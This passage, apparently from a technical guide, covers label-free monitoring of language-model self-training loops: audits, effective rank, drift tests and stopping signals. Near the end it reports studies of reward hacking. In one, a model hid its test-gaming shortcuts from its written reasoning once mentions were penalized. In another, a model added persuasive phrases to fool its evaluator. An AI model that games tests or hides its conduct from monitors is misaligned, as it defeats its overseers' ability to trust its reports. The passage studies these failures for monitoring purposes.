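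### Sending disagreements to an audit

Disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong, so a team needs people to judge at least some of the answers.

In a stratified audit, people judge a sample of the answers on which the checkpoint and the reference model disagree and a sample of those on which they agree. Most errors are likely to be among the disagreements, but judging only those would miss errors that both models make. For example, if the reference model disagrees with 2,000 of a checkpoint's 10,000 answers, people might judge 200 of those and 200 of the other 8,000.

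| Group | Answers | Judged | Wrong | Estimated errors in group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models disagree | 2,000 | 200 | 110 | 1,100 |
| Models agree | 8,000 | 200 | 20 | 800 |

The estimated error rate is 1,900 in 10,000, or 19%. An audit of the disagreements alone would have missed 800 errors, about 42% of the total.

The best way to divide the labels depends on what they are for. Judging 200 answers from each group finds 130 errors, compared with about 76 in a simple random sample of 400, so an equal split is good for collecting examples of what is going wrong. But it hardly improves the estimate of accuracy, reducing the margin from ±3.8 points to about ±3.6. The most precise estimate, with a margin of ±3.3 points, comes from giving about 280 of the 400 labels to the answers on which the models agree, because that group is much larger.

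The sample of agreements also lets the audit detect a silent decline. Suppose a few rounds later the models disagree on only 10% of answers, and 55% of those are still wrong, but the error rate among the agreements has risen from 10% to 20%. Disagreement has halved, yet the overall error rate has risen from 19% to 23.5%.

The judges should follow the same procedure in both groups, without knowing which group an answer came from. If they see the reference model's answer only when it differs, they will probably catch a larger share of the errors among the disagreements than among the agreements, which will bias the weighted estimate however many answers are sampled.

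## Narrowing of the model's internal representations

A team can examine a model's internal activations without labels or a second model. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a list of numbers called an *activation vector*. In Qwen3-0.6B, a small model with 28 layers, each vector contains 1,024 numbers. If training makes these vectors more alike, the model may be losing distinctions it needs. Some researchers hope to detect this before the model's answers get worse.

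### Effective rank

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as a point on a sheet of paper. A thousand points scattered across the sheet spread in two directions, but if they all lie close to one line through the centre, they spread almost entirely in one. Similarly, vectors of 1,024 numbers can spread in 1,024 directions but may spread mostly in far fewer.

*Effective rank* estimates how many directions a set of vectors really uses. A standard calculation, the singular value decomposition, finds a set of perpendicular directions and gives each a *singular value*, which is larger the further the vectors extend that way. Dividing each singular value by their sum gives shares *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, and the effective rank is the exponential of their entropy:

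exp(−Σ *p* log *p*).

This is the same calculation as for the effective number of next-token choices, so four shares of 0.25 again give 4, and shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give about 1.2. The ordinary rank is 4 in both cases, because it counts every direction with a singular value above zero.

Some researchers subtract the average vector first and use the squares of the singular values, which gives the strongest directions more weight. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) reports that one direction accounted for 99.5% of the variance in a middle layer of Qwen3-0.6B before any further training. The effective rank there was 120 with singular values but only 1.06 with their squares, so the squared version could barely fall any further. Scaling all the vectors to the same length first raised it to 309.

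### Collapse, inactive neurons and tight clusters

*Representation collapse* is a severe narrowing in which the activations for different inputs become almost identical or vary in only a few directions. It can happen even when output entropy is high. In *No Representation, No Trust*, Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) trained agents to play video games and control simulated robots. When the agents' representations collapsed, their output entropy was high because they chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation.

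Collapse also differs from a loss of active neurons. A neuron is *dead* if it outputs zero for every input in a batch, and *dormant* if it is almost inactive. In those collapsed agents, most neurons in the last hidden layer were dead, which lowers the rank. But the rank can also drop while every neuron stays active, if their outputs all rise and fall together.

A classifier can be highly accurate even when its representations have low rank. *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes *neural collapse* as a late stage of supervised training in which the vectors for each class draw together and the class averages spread out evenly. With ten classes, the vectors then vary in only nine directions, and the classifier may be very accurate because it has learned to ignore irrelevant differences. But the clusters form around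 whatever labels the training used, so a network that has fully learned wrong pseudo-labels could form equally tight clusters.

### Evidence from image models and game-playing agents

The case for monitoring rank began with image models that learn without labels by producing similar vectors for altered versions of the same picture. *RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) compared the effective rank of 110 such models with their accuracy on 11 datasets. Choosing training settings by rank worked almost as well as choosing them with labels. A high rank was necessary for good performance but didn't guarantee it, and on a set of car photographs the best model from one training method didn't have the highest rank. The paper advises against using rank to compare models from different methods. Because it studied finished models, its results don't show whether rank falls before accuracy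 does.

Moalla and colleagues tracked agents during training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They counted the directions needed to capture 99% of the variance in the last hidden layer, a measure of the layer's rank. The rank fell in five of six Atari games and performance collapsed in three, so in at least two games the rank fell without a collapse in performance.

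The representations deteriorated gradually, but the final drop in rank coincided with the drop in performance. Moalla and colleagues didn't measure how much warning the earlier decline would have given. They did find that penalizing changes to the last layers' inputs kept the rank higher and prevented collapse in two games, which is evidence that the representations affect performance.

### Rank in language models

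A falling rank is even harder to interpret in language models, because it often accompanies improvement. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) measured the effective rank of the last token's activations in an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. The rank rose during training on example answers and on human preferences, then fell steadily during reinforcement learning with checked answers. After 2,400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model solved more competition problems than before when allowed 16 tries, but fewer when allowed 256. The fall in rank therefore accompanied both a gain in reliability and a loss of variety, and the study doesn't show that it caused either.

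Some narrowing is deliberate. *Right Makes Might* (2026) describes a method that rewards correct solutions for having similar activations at a chosen position. In a majority-vote loop, the same reward would also make activations more similar among solutions that share a wrong answer.

Narrowing can also be temporary. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) examined Pythia language models early in ordinary pretraining. The average cosine similarity between activation vectors, which is 1 when they all point the same way, jumped from between 0.4 and 0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. An alarm based on similarity would therefore have gone off during normal training.

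Specialisation that helps a model now may make it worse at learning new tasks later. Liu and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks and reported results for one sequence. The score on the latest task rose overall from 54.2 to 70.1, while normalised effective rank fell from 0.74 to 0.58 and the score after brief training on a new task fell from 71.0 to 60.7. This would matter to a team that plans to keep training, but the evidence is weak because the results table doesn't name the model or give margins of error, and the scores for different stages come from different tasks.

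Low rank may also reflect training settings more than quality. In *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models*, Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained 108 small models and mainly studied the weight matrix that turns the last activations into next-token scores. Batch size and weight decay strongly affected this matrix's effective rank, and models of the same size with nearly the same loss could differ in rank by a factor of two. In one small Pythia model, a sudden drop in rank coincided with worsening loss. A similar model reached a low rank gradually without its loss worsening, so the speed of a drop may be more informative than its size.

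Extreme collapse damages a network. In *Force without transmission* (2026), collapsed networks had losses of 7.55 to 7.63 nats, almost as bad as the 7.64 of a model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency. Their rank didn't recover in 4,000 further steps, and none of the penalties added to the training objective repaired it. But a few lines of such a network's output would probably reveal the problem too.

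### Whether the internal change comes first

No published study appears to measure the rank of hidden activations in a label-free language-model loop and show that it changes before accuracy falls. The closest studies use setups that differ from such a loop in important ways. If a direction shared by all the problems drives some collapses, as Ding argues, activations for unrelated problems might become more alike, but this is untested in language models.

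Zhang reports that when a small language model trained repeatedly on its own stories, an internal signal typically appeared in generation 4, two generations before visible collapse, across five runs. The signal was mainly a halving of output entropy, supplemented by how much the average activation vector changed between generations. Zhang leaves effective rank to future work.

The lead also depends on Zhang counting a collapse as visible only when perplexity exceeds five times its lowest value. Applying the same rules to the GPT-2 experiment gives a lead of three generations, from generation 4 to generation 7. But perplexity had begun to rise in generation 3 and had more than doubled by generation 4, from 23.0 to 50.1, so anyone watching it would have noticed the problem at least as early.

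Gu, Pang and colleagues (*SIGMA*, 2026) ran a similar loop for 50 generations and found strong narrowing, but in the generated text rather than the model's internal representations. They used a separate, frozen model to turn each output into a vector of 384 numbers. When each generation continued training the previous model, the spread of these vectors, averaged geometrically over all directions, shrank by a factor of about 55. When training restarted from the original model each time, the spread shrank by a factor of only 1.5. The main results don't include accuracy, so they can't show whether narrowing comes before a drop in accuracy.

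*Monitoring Neural Training with Topology* (Kalinowski, 2026) combines several measures of the shape formed by activation vectors into a *collapse index*. In two of three small models trained to rate how similar sentences are, the index rose about four to five epochs (passes through the training data) before performance dropped. However, Kalinowski calculated each lead afterwards by picking the best-fitting delay, and considered only delays in which the index came first. The same method gave a lead of about three epochs for the third model, BERT, even though a higher index tended to precede better performance in that model.

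In the strictest test, Wang trained three copies of Qwen3-0.6B, with different random seeds, normally for 300 steps on written instructions and answers. Wang then split each copy into four branches and trained them for another 600 steps. One branch continued normally, one had a learning rate 15 times as high, one trained repeatedly on the same eight examples, and one switched to mathematics problems at eight times the usual learning rate. Every ten steps, Wang measured each branch's activations on the same 256 texts. The alarm thresholds for each seed were set using the normal branches from the other two.

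The internal alarm tracked five measures and responded to both rises and falls. It went off within 60 steps in all nine altered branches, but it also went off in all three normal branches. The model's error in predicting the same 256 texts, which also takes no human labels to measure, crossed its own threshold before the alarm in six of the altered branches and at the same step in two. The alarm came first in the remaining branch, by ten steps.

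Effective rank didn't always fall when a model was damaged, either. In a separate comparison, a model trained for 1,000 steps on the eight repeated examples had a prediction error 75% higher than the normal model's, but its effective rank was 329, compared with the normal model's 175. A monitor that treated low rank as a sign of damage would have rated the damaged model the healthiest.

These results come from supervised training of one small model, so they may not carry over to a self-training loop. Prediction error on ordinary text would be a less useful sign of degradation there, because a model could keep predicting such text well while settling on wrong answers to mathematics problems. Rank might not detect the wrong answers either.

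### Layers, prompts and tokens

Effective rank can rise in some layers of a model while falling in others. *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) trained a language model to forecast time series. As its forecasts improved, the early and late layers lost effective rank while the middle layers gained it. Average rank fell moderately when measured on time series but sharply when measured on text, so the same training could look like mild specialisation or severe forgetting, depending on the input.

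Each measurement also has to use the same tokens. Li and colleagues used one vector per text, taken from its last token, while Wang used every token. Liu and colleagues found that safety training narrowed mainly the later parts of responses, which measuring only the prompt would miss. If a team measures activations on the model's own solutions, rank may fall only because the solutions have become more alike.

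Even a perfectly measured rank can't show which answers are right. In the invoice example, it would be the same for either date format.

A change in a few strong directions could also shift effective rank considerably with little effect on the model's answers. When Li and colleagues removed the ten strongest directions from OLMo-2-7B's representations, accuracy on a set of science questions fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. It fell to 15.5% when they kept only those ten.

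### A fair test of early warning

A fair test would use a fixed set of questions and written solutions that the loop never trains on, along with some ordinary text. Researchers would record activations at the same layers and token positions at every checkpoint and run a frozen control to measure numerical noise.

The test also needs healthy runs for comparison, because useful training can lower the rank. These runs would use the same starting model, questions and number of steps, but with rewards based on true answers, and the researchers would have to confirm that accuracy did not fall. *SADL* (2026) makes a similar comparison, defining a drop in rank relative to a reference run with the same random seed. It notes that such a drop doesn't require a loss of task success.

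Suppose effective rank starts at 190 and falls to between 160 and 175 by step 300 in the healthy runs, but to 140 in a self-training run. The warning comes 150 steps early if accuracy in that run first drops by 3 points at step 450, but too late if it drops at step 250. The researchers would have to choose both the alarm threshold and the size of the accuracy drop before seeing the self-training results, and allow for a rise in rank as well as a fall. They should also check whether signals that take less compute, such as solution length, would have given the same warning.

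Setting a reliable threshold takes many healthy runs. If the threshold is the most extreme value from two healthy runs, a third has a one in three chance of exceeding it. Wang tracked five measures in two directions, so false alarms were likely. Showing that the false-alarm rate is below 5% would take about 60 healthy runs without an alarm, by the rule of three. Those runs would take about half a day on one graphics processor at Wang's speed of 9 to 13 minutes per branch, but reinforcement learning on a larger model would take far more computing time.

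A team without labels couldn't produce these healthy runs for its own task. It would have to use a threshold from a task with known answers, but the effects of training settings that Kulkarni and colleagues found make it doubtful that the threshold would be right for the team's task.

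## Drift tests borrowed from production monitoring

Organizations often have to monitor a deployed model before any labels arrive. A bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains weeks later, and a hospital may wait months or years to see whether a prediction was right. In the meantime, many teams test for *drift*, a change over time in the model's inputs, its outputs or the relation between them. Most of these tests assume that the model is fixed and the data changes, whereas a self-training loop changes the model and may keep the data fixed.

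### Three kinds of shift

The usual classification depends on what has changed. The examples here are for a model that detects card fraud.

| Type | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | How common each kind of payment is | How likely each kind is to be fraud | More customers shop abroad, where payments are as risky as before |
| Label shift | How common fraud is | What fraudulent and honest payments look like | A gang commits twice as many frauds by its usual methods |
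| Concept drift | How likely a given kind of payment is to be fraud | Possibly everything the bank can see without labels | Thieves start making small supermarket payments that look like everyone else's |

*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) added artificial drift to a set of about 590,000 transactions. A combination of label-free indicators detected covariate shift in every monitoring window but missed concept drift that left the inputs unchanged. The two-worlds argument implies that any label-free monitor would have missed it.

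Silent degradation resembles concept drift when a monitor measures only the agreement rate. Answers with 90% agreement might be right 90% of the time at first but only 60% five rounds later.

### Comparing an old sample with a new one

A *two-sample test* measures how surprising the difference between two samples would be if both came from the same distribution. For example, a team might sort a model's answers by confidence at the start and again later, then compare the two samples.

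| Confidence | Reference sample | New sample |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90% | 50% | 65% |
| 70% to 90% | 30% | 25% |
| Below 70% | 20% | 10% |

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the share of values below every cut-off between two samples and takes the largest gap. The share below 70% confidence fell by 10 points, and the share at or below 90% fell by 15. If 15 points is the largest gap, the difference is significant at the 5% level once each sample contains about 165 answers.

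*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) can compare whole lists of numbers, such as activation vectors. It uses a similarity score that is 1 for identical items and approaches 0 as they move apart. The squared discrepancy is the average similarity within the old sample, plus the average within the new one, minus twice the average between the two. If the averages are 0.6, 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.2. The team then shuffles items between the samples many times and recalculates to check whether chance alone would produce a value that large.

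A third method trains a classifier to tell old items from new ones, then tests it on held-out items. If the two samples are the same size and come from the same distribution, the classifier should be right about half the time. It would then get at least 60 out of 100 right by chance about 3% of the time. The classifier also shows which items look most typical of the new data, so people can read those first.

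*Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared these tests on two collections of small images altered with noise, rotations and other changes. The best method ran a separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each of an image classifier's output probabilities. It detected 47% of the shifts with 100 new images and 70% with 1,000. A classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected 21% and 51%, respectively.

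The tests also flagged harmless changes. Photographs of objects from new angles triggered an alarm, although the model recognised the objects as well as before. The standard test set of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, also triggered an alarm, apparently because its sixes lean slightly less than those in the training set.

### The population stability index

Banks often use a simpler measure, the *population stability index* (PSI). It divides the data into bins and adds up

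(*P* − *Q*) · ln(*P*/*Q*)

over all bins, where *Q* is a bin's share of the reference sample and *P* its share of the new one. For the confidence table, the three terms are 0.039, 0.009 and 0.069, which makes a PSI of about 0.12. According to a common rule of thumb in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023), a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. The example is therefore just above the line for attention.

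This rule ignores sample size. With 100 answers in each sample, chance alone would give a PSI of at least 0.12 about 5% of the time. With 1,000 in each, that would almost never happen. More bins add more noise. With ten bins and 100 answers per sample, the PSI would average about 0.18 even if nothing had changed. Noise can also hide a change. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated a shift with a PSI of roughly 0.25, and 27.5% of the simulated samples fell below that cut-off.

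PSI has two further weaknesses for monitoring a loop. Its value stays the same if the old and new distributions are swapped, so it doesn't show whether confidence rose or fell. It also becomes infinite if a bin is empty in one sample but not the other, and sharpening can easily empty the lowest confidence bin. A team can avoid infinite values by merging small bins, as long as it uses the same bins for every checkpoint.

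### Turning confidence into an accuracy figure

Drift tests measure change, but a team usually wants to know accuracy. Garg and colleagues proposed estimating it with *average thresholded confidence*, which uses a labelled set to choose a confidence threshold. If the model gets 80% of that set right, the team picks the threshold that 80% of its answers exceed. The estimated accuracy on new data is the share of answers above the same threshold. The answers above the threshold needn't be the right ones, because the method only matches the totals.

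For fixed classifiers, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods across a range of image and language datasets. Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023) showed in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation* that the estimate depends only on how the confidence score ranks the answers, so squaring every score, for example, would not change it.

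*Confidence-based performance estimation* (CBPE) estimates a classifier's accuracy by averaging the calibrated probabilities that its predictions are correct. Suppose a spam filter marks three messages as spam, with spam probabilities of 90%, 80% and 60%, and lets through two with spam probabilities of 30% and 10%. The expected number of spam messages among the three marked is 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.3, and the expected number of ordinary messages among the other two is 0.7 + 0.9 = 1.6. The estimated accuracy is therefore 3.9 out of 5, or 78%. The same sums also give estimates of how much spam the filter misses and how much ordinary mail it blocks.

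Confidence-based Performance Estimation (CBPE) is accurate if the probabilities are well calibrated and there are enough observations, according to the documentation for NannyML, a widely used monitoring library. The calibration has to hold for the current data, and *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) warns that drift erodes it. In *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) developed a version that adapts to covariate shift. Concept drift remains a problem, and Solozobov notes that CBPE typically overestimates performance when it occurs.

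Self-training breaks both estimators. Suppose a team set the threshold when 80% of answers lay above it, and sharpening has since raised that share to 92%. The accuracy estimate is now 92%, whether actual accuracy has risen to 92%, stayed at 80% or fallen to 60%.

The earlier example of 100 questions shows how quickly this can happen. Before training, the most common answer was right on 60 questions, where it had 55% agreement, and wrong on the other 40, where it had 40%. A threshold of 50% therefore gives a perfect estimate of 60%. After one round, the wrong answers have 57% agreement, so all 100 questions are above the threshold. The estimate rises to 100%, but the most common answer is still right on only 60. Maaz and colleagues' result doesn't help, because it applies when the same scoring rule produces both the threshold and the new scores. Here, training raised the scores but didn't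 change the threshold.

A team could set a new threshold with fresh labels after every round, but it could use those same labels to measure the checkpoint's accuracy on that kind of question directly. The estimators are more useful after training ends, when the model is fixed and its users' questions start to change.

### Tests for harmful shift

Since many shifts are harmless, recent work tries to raise an alarm only when errors increase. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, do this with labels, which may arrive late. They use a confidence sequence to compute a lower limit on the current error rate, and raise an alarm when that limit exceeds an upper limit on the original rate plus a tolerance. If the upper limit on the original rate is 22% and the tolerance is 5 percentage points, the alarm goes off when the lower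 limit on the current rate exceeds 27%.

It can be hard to guess which changes are harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas tested a digit classifier on images with blur, scribbled zigzags or a shifted digit. Only shifting the digit consistently reduced accuracy, even though it looks like the least serious change to a person.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) replaces the labels with a second model that predicts the first model's errors. The method uses old labelled data to choose a cut-off that separates likely errors from the rest, then tracks how many new inputs exceed it. In tests with artificial shifts, it detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. On US census data from different states and years, it detected only 48% of harmful shifts, but 1.9% of its alarms were false. Its guarantee against false alarms assumes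 that harmless inputs don't start to look like errors more often than before.

Other methods test how easily the model's predictions can change. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced D3M, which draws many plausible variants of a model's last layer and finds the one that disagrees most with the original. D3M raises an alarm if this disagreement is higher than on familiar data. With 50 unlabelled examples and a false-alarm rate below 10%, it detected 69% of harmful shifts in heart-disease data, 74% in a set of everyday images and 99% in tissue scans. An MMD test detected 27%, 5% and 69% respectively. The heart-disease result varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

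*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) presents CALD, which briefly trains part of a model to contradict its own predictions on a new batch while still answering a few labelled examples correctly. This is easier when the new data are unlike the old, so an unusually low error on the labelled examples triggers an alarm. The study compared CALD with 15 other methods on 14 datasets, using two models for tabular data, TabPFN and TabICL. It counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 points. The table averages the study's results over the seven harmful and seven harmless shifts.

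| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| The model's highest class probability | 95% | 55% |
| CALD with TabPFN | 77% | 53% |
| CALD with TabICL | 95% | 43% |

All of these methods had thresholds meant to give 5% false alarms when nothing changed, but harmless changes set them off far more often. On one income dataset, the MMD test raised an alarm every time, even though accuracy rose by 9.4 points. CALD with TabICL had the best balance, but it was only modestly better than a simple confidence check. The comparison also favours CALD, because the researchers used known shifted data to choose its learning rate for each dataset.

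Part of the problem is unavoidable because accuracy changes only when data move into or out of the regions where the model makes mistakes, while a test on the inputs also responds to movement elsewhere.

Even the 5% figure assumes that the reference data resemble an ordinary period. In *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026), thresholds set on shuffled data gave false-alarm rates of 68% to 99% on two real datasets in their natural order. Thresholds set on naturally ordered data removed the false alarms, but the detectors then missed almost all of the deliberately introduced damage.

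Tests that detect any change, harmful or not, can be reliable if they have a good control. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) describes a system that monitored language models that detect unsafe text. In each of 800 trials, one stream of text changed in a known way, for example through paraphrasing, while a parallel stream stayed the same. The system identified the change in 86.8% of trials, with false-alarm rates of 2% to 10%. It eventually raised an alarm in every changed stream, so its failures were alarms that came too early or in the unchanged stream.

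### What is different in a self-training loop

If a loop trains on the same questions in every round, tests on its inputs can't detect degradation in the model. The error predictor of Amoukou and colleagues uses only the input, so it would give the same estimate after ten rounds as before the first, however much the model had changed.

Tests on outputs have the opposite problem. Training is supposed to change the answers, so with enough data an output test should raise an alarm in every successful run, just as it would if accuracy fell.

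The tests for harmful shift may instead fail to flag degradation. D3M and CALD both depend on how easily a model's predictions can change, and sharpening makes wrong answers harder to change. The studies tested these methods on fixed models, so they don't show how the methods would perform on a model trained on its own mistakes.

Some loops, such as R-Zero, also write their own questions, so an error in one round can affect the questions the model trains on in the next. Because R-Zero filters its questions by agreement, the agreement rates of the questions it keeps may look similar from round to round even as a larger share of those questions is invalid.

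### Comparisons that still work

Drift tests are most useful on the questions a loop generates, because those can change in ways nobody intended. The team should compare each round with a fixed reference, such as the first round's questions, since comparing only neighbouring rounds can miss a slow change. Suppose the mix of algebra, geometry and counting problems moves in six equal steps from 50/30/20% to 80/15/5%. The PSI between neighbouring rounds never exceeds 0.02, but the PSI between the first and last rounds is 0.45.

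The team can compare the wording and content of questions by turning them into vectors with a separate, frozen model. If they used the current checkpoint, changes in the model would be mixed with changes in the questions. A classifier trained to tell early questions from late ones can then pick out the most typical late questions for people to read. Those may be harder, which is often the aim, or badly posed.

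A fixed set of prompts that the loop never trains on helps separate changes in the questions from changes in the model. The team runs the starting model and the current checkpoint on both these prompts and the newest questions. If the starting model's outputs differ between the two sets, the questions have changed. If the two models' outputs differ on the fixed prompts by more than a frozen control would, the model has changed. Repeating the comparison for saved checkpoints shows which rounds had the largest changes, so the team can audit those first.

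If the model already has users, drift tests on their questions can also show when an old audit sample needs replacing.

### What an alarm should trigger

In production, teams often respond to drift by retraining the model on recent data. In a self-training loop, retraining would repeat the process that may have caused the drift. It is safer to pause training, keep the checkpoint, and first rule out technical causes such as a new prompt format, length limit or software version.

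If the change is real, people need to judge some answers. Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the items that look most typical of the new data, and found that labelling 0.1% to 1% of the new items could indicate whether a shift was harmful. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) recommends labelling the items that contribute most to the uncertainty of a label-free estimate, because the estimate's error can grow steadily over time. Neither method is enough for a self-training loop, where the worst errors may be confident answers to ordinary questions. The team also needs a paired audit of the current checkpoint against the starting model on a random sample.

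An alarm is useful only if it changes when the team audits. A test on the answers that goes off after every round is no more useful than scheduling an audit after every round. Drift in the questions the model writes for itself is a better trigger for an extra audit. But the absence of drift is no reason to cancel a planned audit, because a model can get worse on questions that haven't changed.

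## How the signals compare and how to combine them

A team that can run only a few audits has to decide which label-free signals should trigger one. Most studies test one kind of signal at a time. The few that tracked several in the same run, alongside a known measure of quality, found that most of the signals failed to detect the decline.

### Several signals in one run

In the 15-round run from *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base fell from a peak of 43.0% in round 4 to 28.9%. Policy entropy, reward variance and two measures of text diversity all failed to detect the decline. But the run scored the model's answers against the correct ones, so it doesn't show how these signals respond to wrong pseudo-labels.

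Another measure in the same study, the entropy over distinct solution paths, did fall along with accuracy. The researchers calculated it at five checkpoints from eight sampled solutions to each of the same 500 held-out problems. It was 1.91 in round 3, 1.85 at the peak, 1.54 in round 8 and 1.17 in round 15. The small drop before the peak gave little warning, but the larger drop by round 8 could have prompted an audit when accuracy was still 38.3%.

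*Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (Kakati, 2026) reports a larger comparison on image encoders, networks that turn each picture into a list of numbers. Kakati generated the pictures from three known quantities and measured how accurately a simple linear model could recover those quantities from the encoder's output. In nine of ten runs with the default settings, this accuracy dropped sharply during training and never returned to its peak.

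Kakati then compared runs that declined with runs that didn't. After the drop, eight of eleven label-free signals consistently looked better in the declining runs; effective rank, for example, rose. The best combination of signal and alarm method, picked with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs of the drop in only 9 of 26 declines, and it also raised alarms in some healthy runs. The checkpoint with the lowest training loss or the highest effective rank always came from after the drop had begun.

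One signal flagged most of the declines on time, but Kakati had computed it by mistake. It compared groups of pictures that shared one of the known quantities and differed in the others, so it required knowledge of how the pictures were made. The results show that nearly every label-free signal can improve while a model gets worse. They don't show how often language-model loops fail this way, because these encoders learn from pairs of pictures and not from their own answers.

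### Learnable information gain

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* proposes another signal, *learnable information gain*, which measures how much new text each round contains. After each round, a small language model, Pythia-160M, trains for one pass on that round's questions and solutions. If ℓ is this small model's average prediction error per token, the gain for round *t* is

*C*ₜ = ℓ(text from round *t*) − ℓ(text from round *t* − 1),

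where the small model has trained only on round *t* − 1. If its error is 1.20 on the old text and 1.35 on the new, the gain is 0.15. A gain near zero means that the new round looks much like the last one.

The stopping rule ends training once the gain has been below 10% of its first-round value for two rounds in a row. In the run above, the gain reached zero in round 3, so the rule would have stopped training in round 4, at the peak. The study also dates the decline to round 9 and claims a six-round lead over it, but accuracy had already fallen almost 5 points by round 8, so the real lead was shorter.

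The study applied the same rule to runs of five other methods, including R-Zero and STaR. In all six runs, the gain fell below the threshold one to four rounds before accuracy peaked.

| Checkpoint kept | Average accuracy over six runs |
|---|---|
| Round 15 | 39.0% |
| Chosen by information gain | 46.3% |
| Chosen with a labelled validation set | 47.0% |
| Best in hindsight | 47.2% |

The rule recovered most of the loss without labels, although the validation set did at least as well in every run. Round 15 is an easy baseline to beat because all six runs had declined by then. The comparison didn't include a shorter fixed limit, such as always stopping after round seven, so it's unclear how much the signal itself contributed.

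The main objection is that new text isn't necessarily correct. If the small model fits the previous round perfectly, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds plus the change in entropy. In the earlier example, where the probability of the more likely of two answers rises from 60% to 95%, the KL divergence is 0.33 and entropy falls by 0.47, so the gain is −0.14 whether or not that answer is correct. A loop can also keep the gain high by generating strange, invalid questions.

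A low gain is a reasonable signal to stop, because a loop that repeats itself has little left to learn even if its answers are right, but a high gain is not evidence that the loop is healthy. The small model has to be fitted to the current task. When a run switched from mathematics to programming, a small model fitted to the mathematics text triggered the alarm two rounds after the peak. Refitting it on the first programming round moved the alarm to one round before the peak.

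### Behavioural counts

Simple counts of a model's actions can also change before its reward does. In Verma's four failed training runs of a search agent, the number of search-and-read steps per question spiked about 15 training steps before the reward fell. Verma treats 1.5 times the usual number as a warning, but calls this a rule of thumb for these runs and "not a universal threshold". The evidence for the 15-step lead is limited, because Verma's summary lists two of the four runs as having learned nothing, and estimating a false-alarm rate would require the same counts from healthy runs.

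The count can also fall. *LEGO-RL* (2026) describes a coding agent that averaged 18.9 turns per task in its first five training steps. Between steps 17 and 25, the average fell from 9.0 to 1.0 and the reward dropped to a tenth of its earlier value. An alarm for spikes would have missed this, but an alarm for a 50% change in either direction would have gone off by step 17, when learning stopped according to the system's own diagnosis.

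Both agents had outside rewards. In a majority-vote loop for mathematics, the closest equivalents are solution length and the share of solutions cut off at the token limit. In one of the runs described earlier, that share jumped one round before accuracy fell.

### When training uses the signal

A signal becomes less useful once training rewards it, because training then favours any behaviour that improves the signal, whether or not the answers get better.

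Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes an accidental example. A penalty for taking shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of solving the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

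Signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common during this small experimental run. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same proportion, 100 would have become 126. The number the model mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. Anyone who counted only the mentioned ones would have concluded that shortcuts had become less common. In a comparable run without the penalty on written reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

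Using a signal to select training data or checkpoints has a similar effect. Sumit and colleagues made their model more overconfident just by keeping its more confident answers. The full method in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* may have this problem too. It uses information gain both to decide when to stop and to give unfamiliar questions and answers more weight in training, which could keep later rounds looking new. The six-run test avoided this because it only monitored the gain.

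A team should keep some signals out of training, filtering and checkpoint selection. Restarting a run until no alarm goes off is also a form of selection, because it favours runs whose damage doesn't trigger the alarms.

### Using labels in training

Labels can also help prevent a decline if the team uses them in training. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on school mathematics problems. The same model evaluated each solution: it was asked "Is the answer correct?", and the reward was the log probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had begun to include phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

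Averaging the rewards from four different evaluator models didn't prevent the collapse. Giving the evaluator the true answer on 10% of the training prompts kept accuracy stable. With true answers on 1% of prompts, accuracy declined only slightly.

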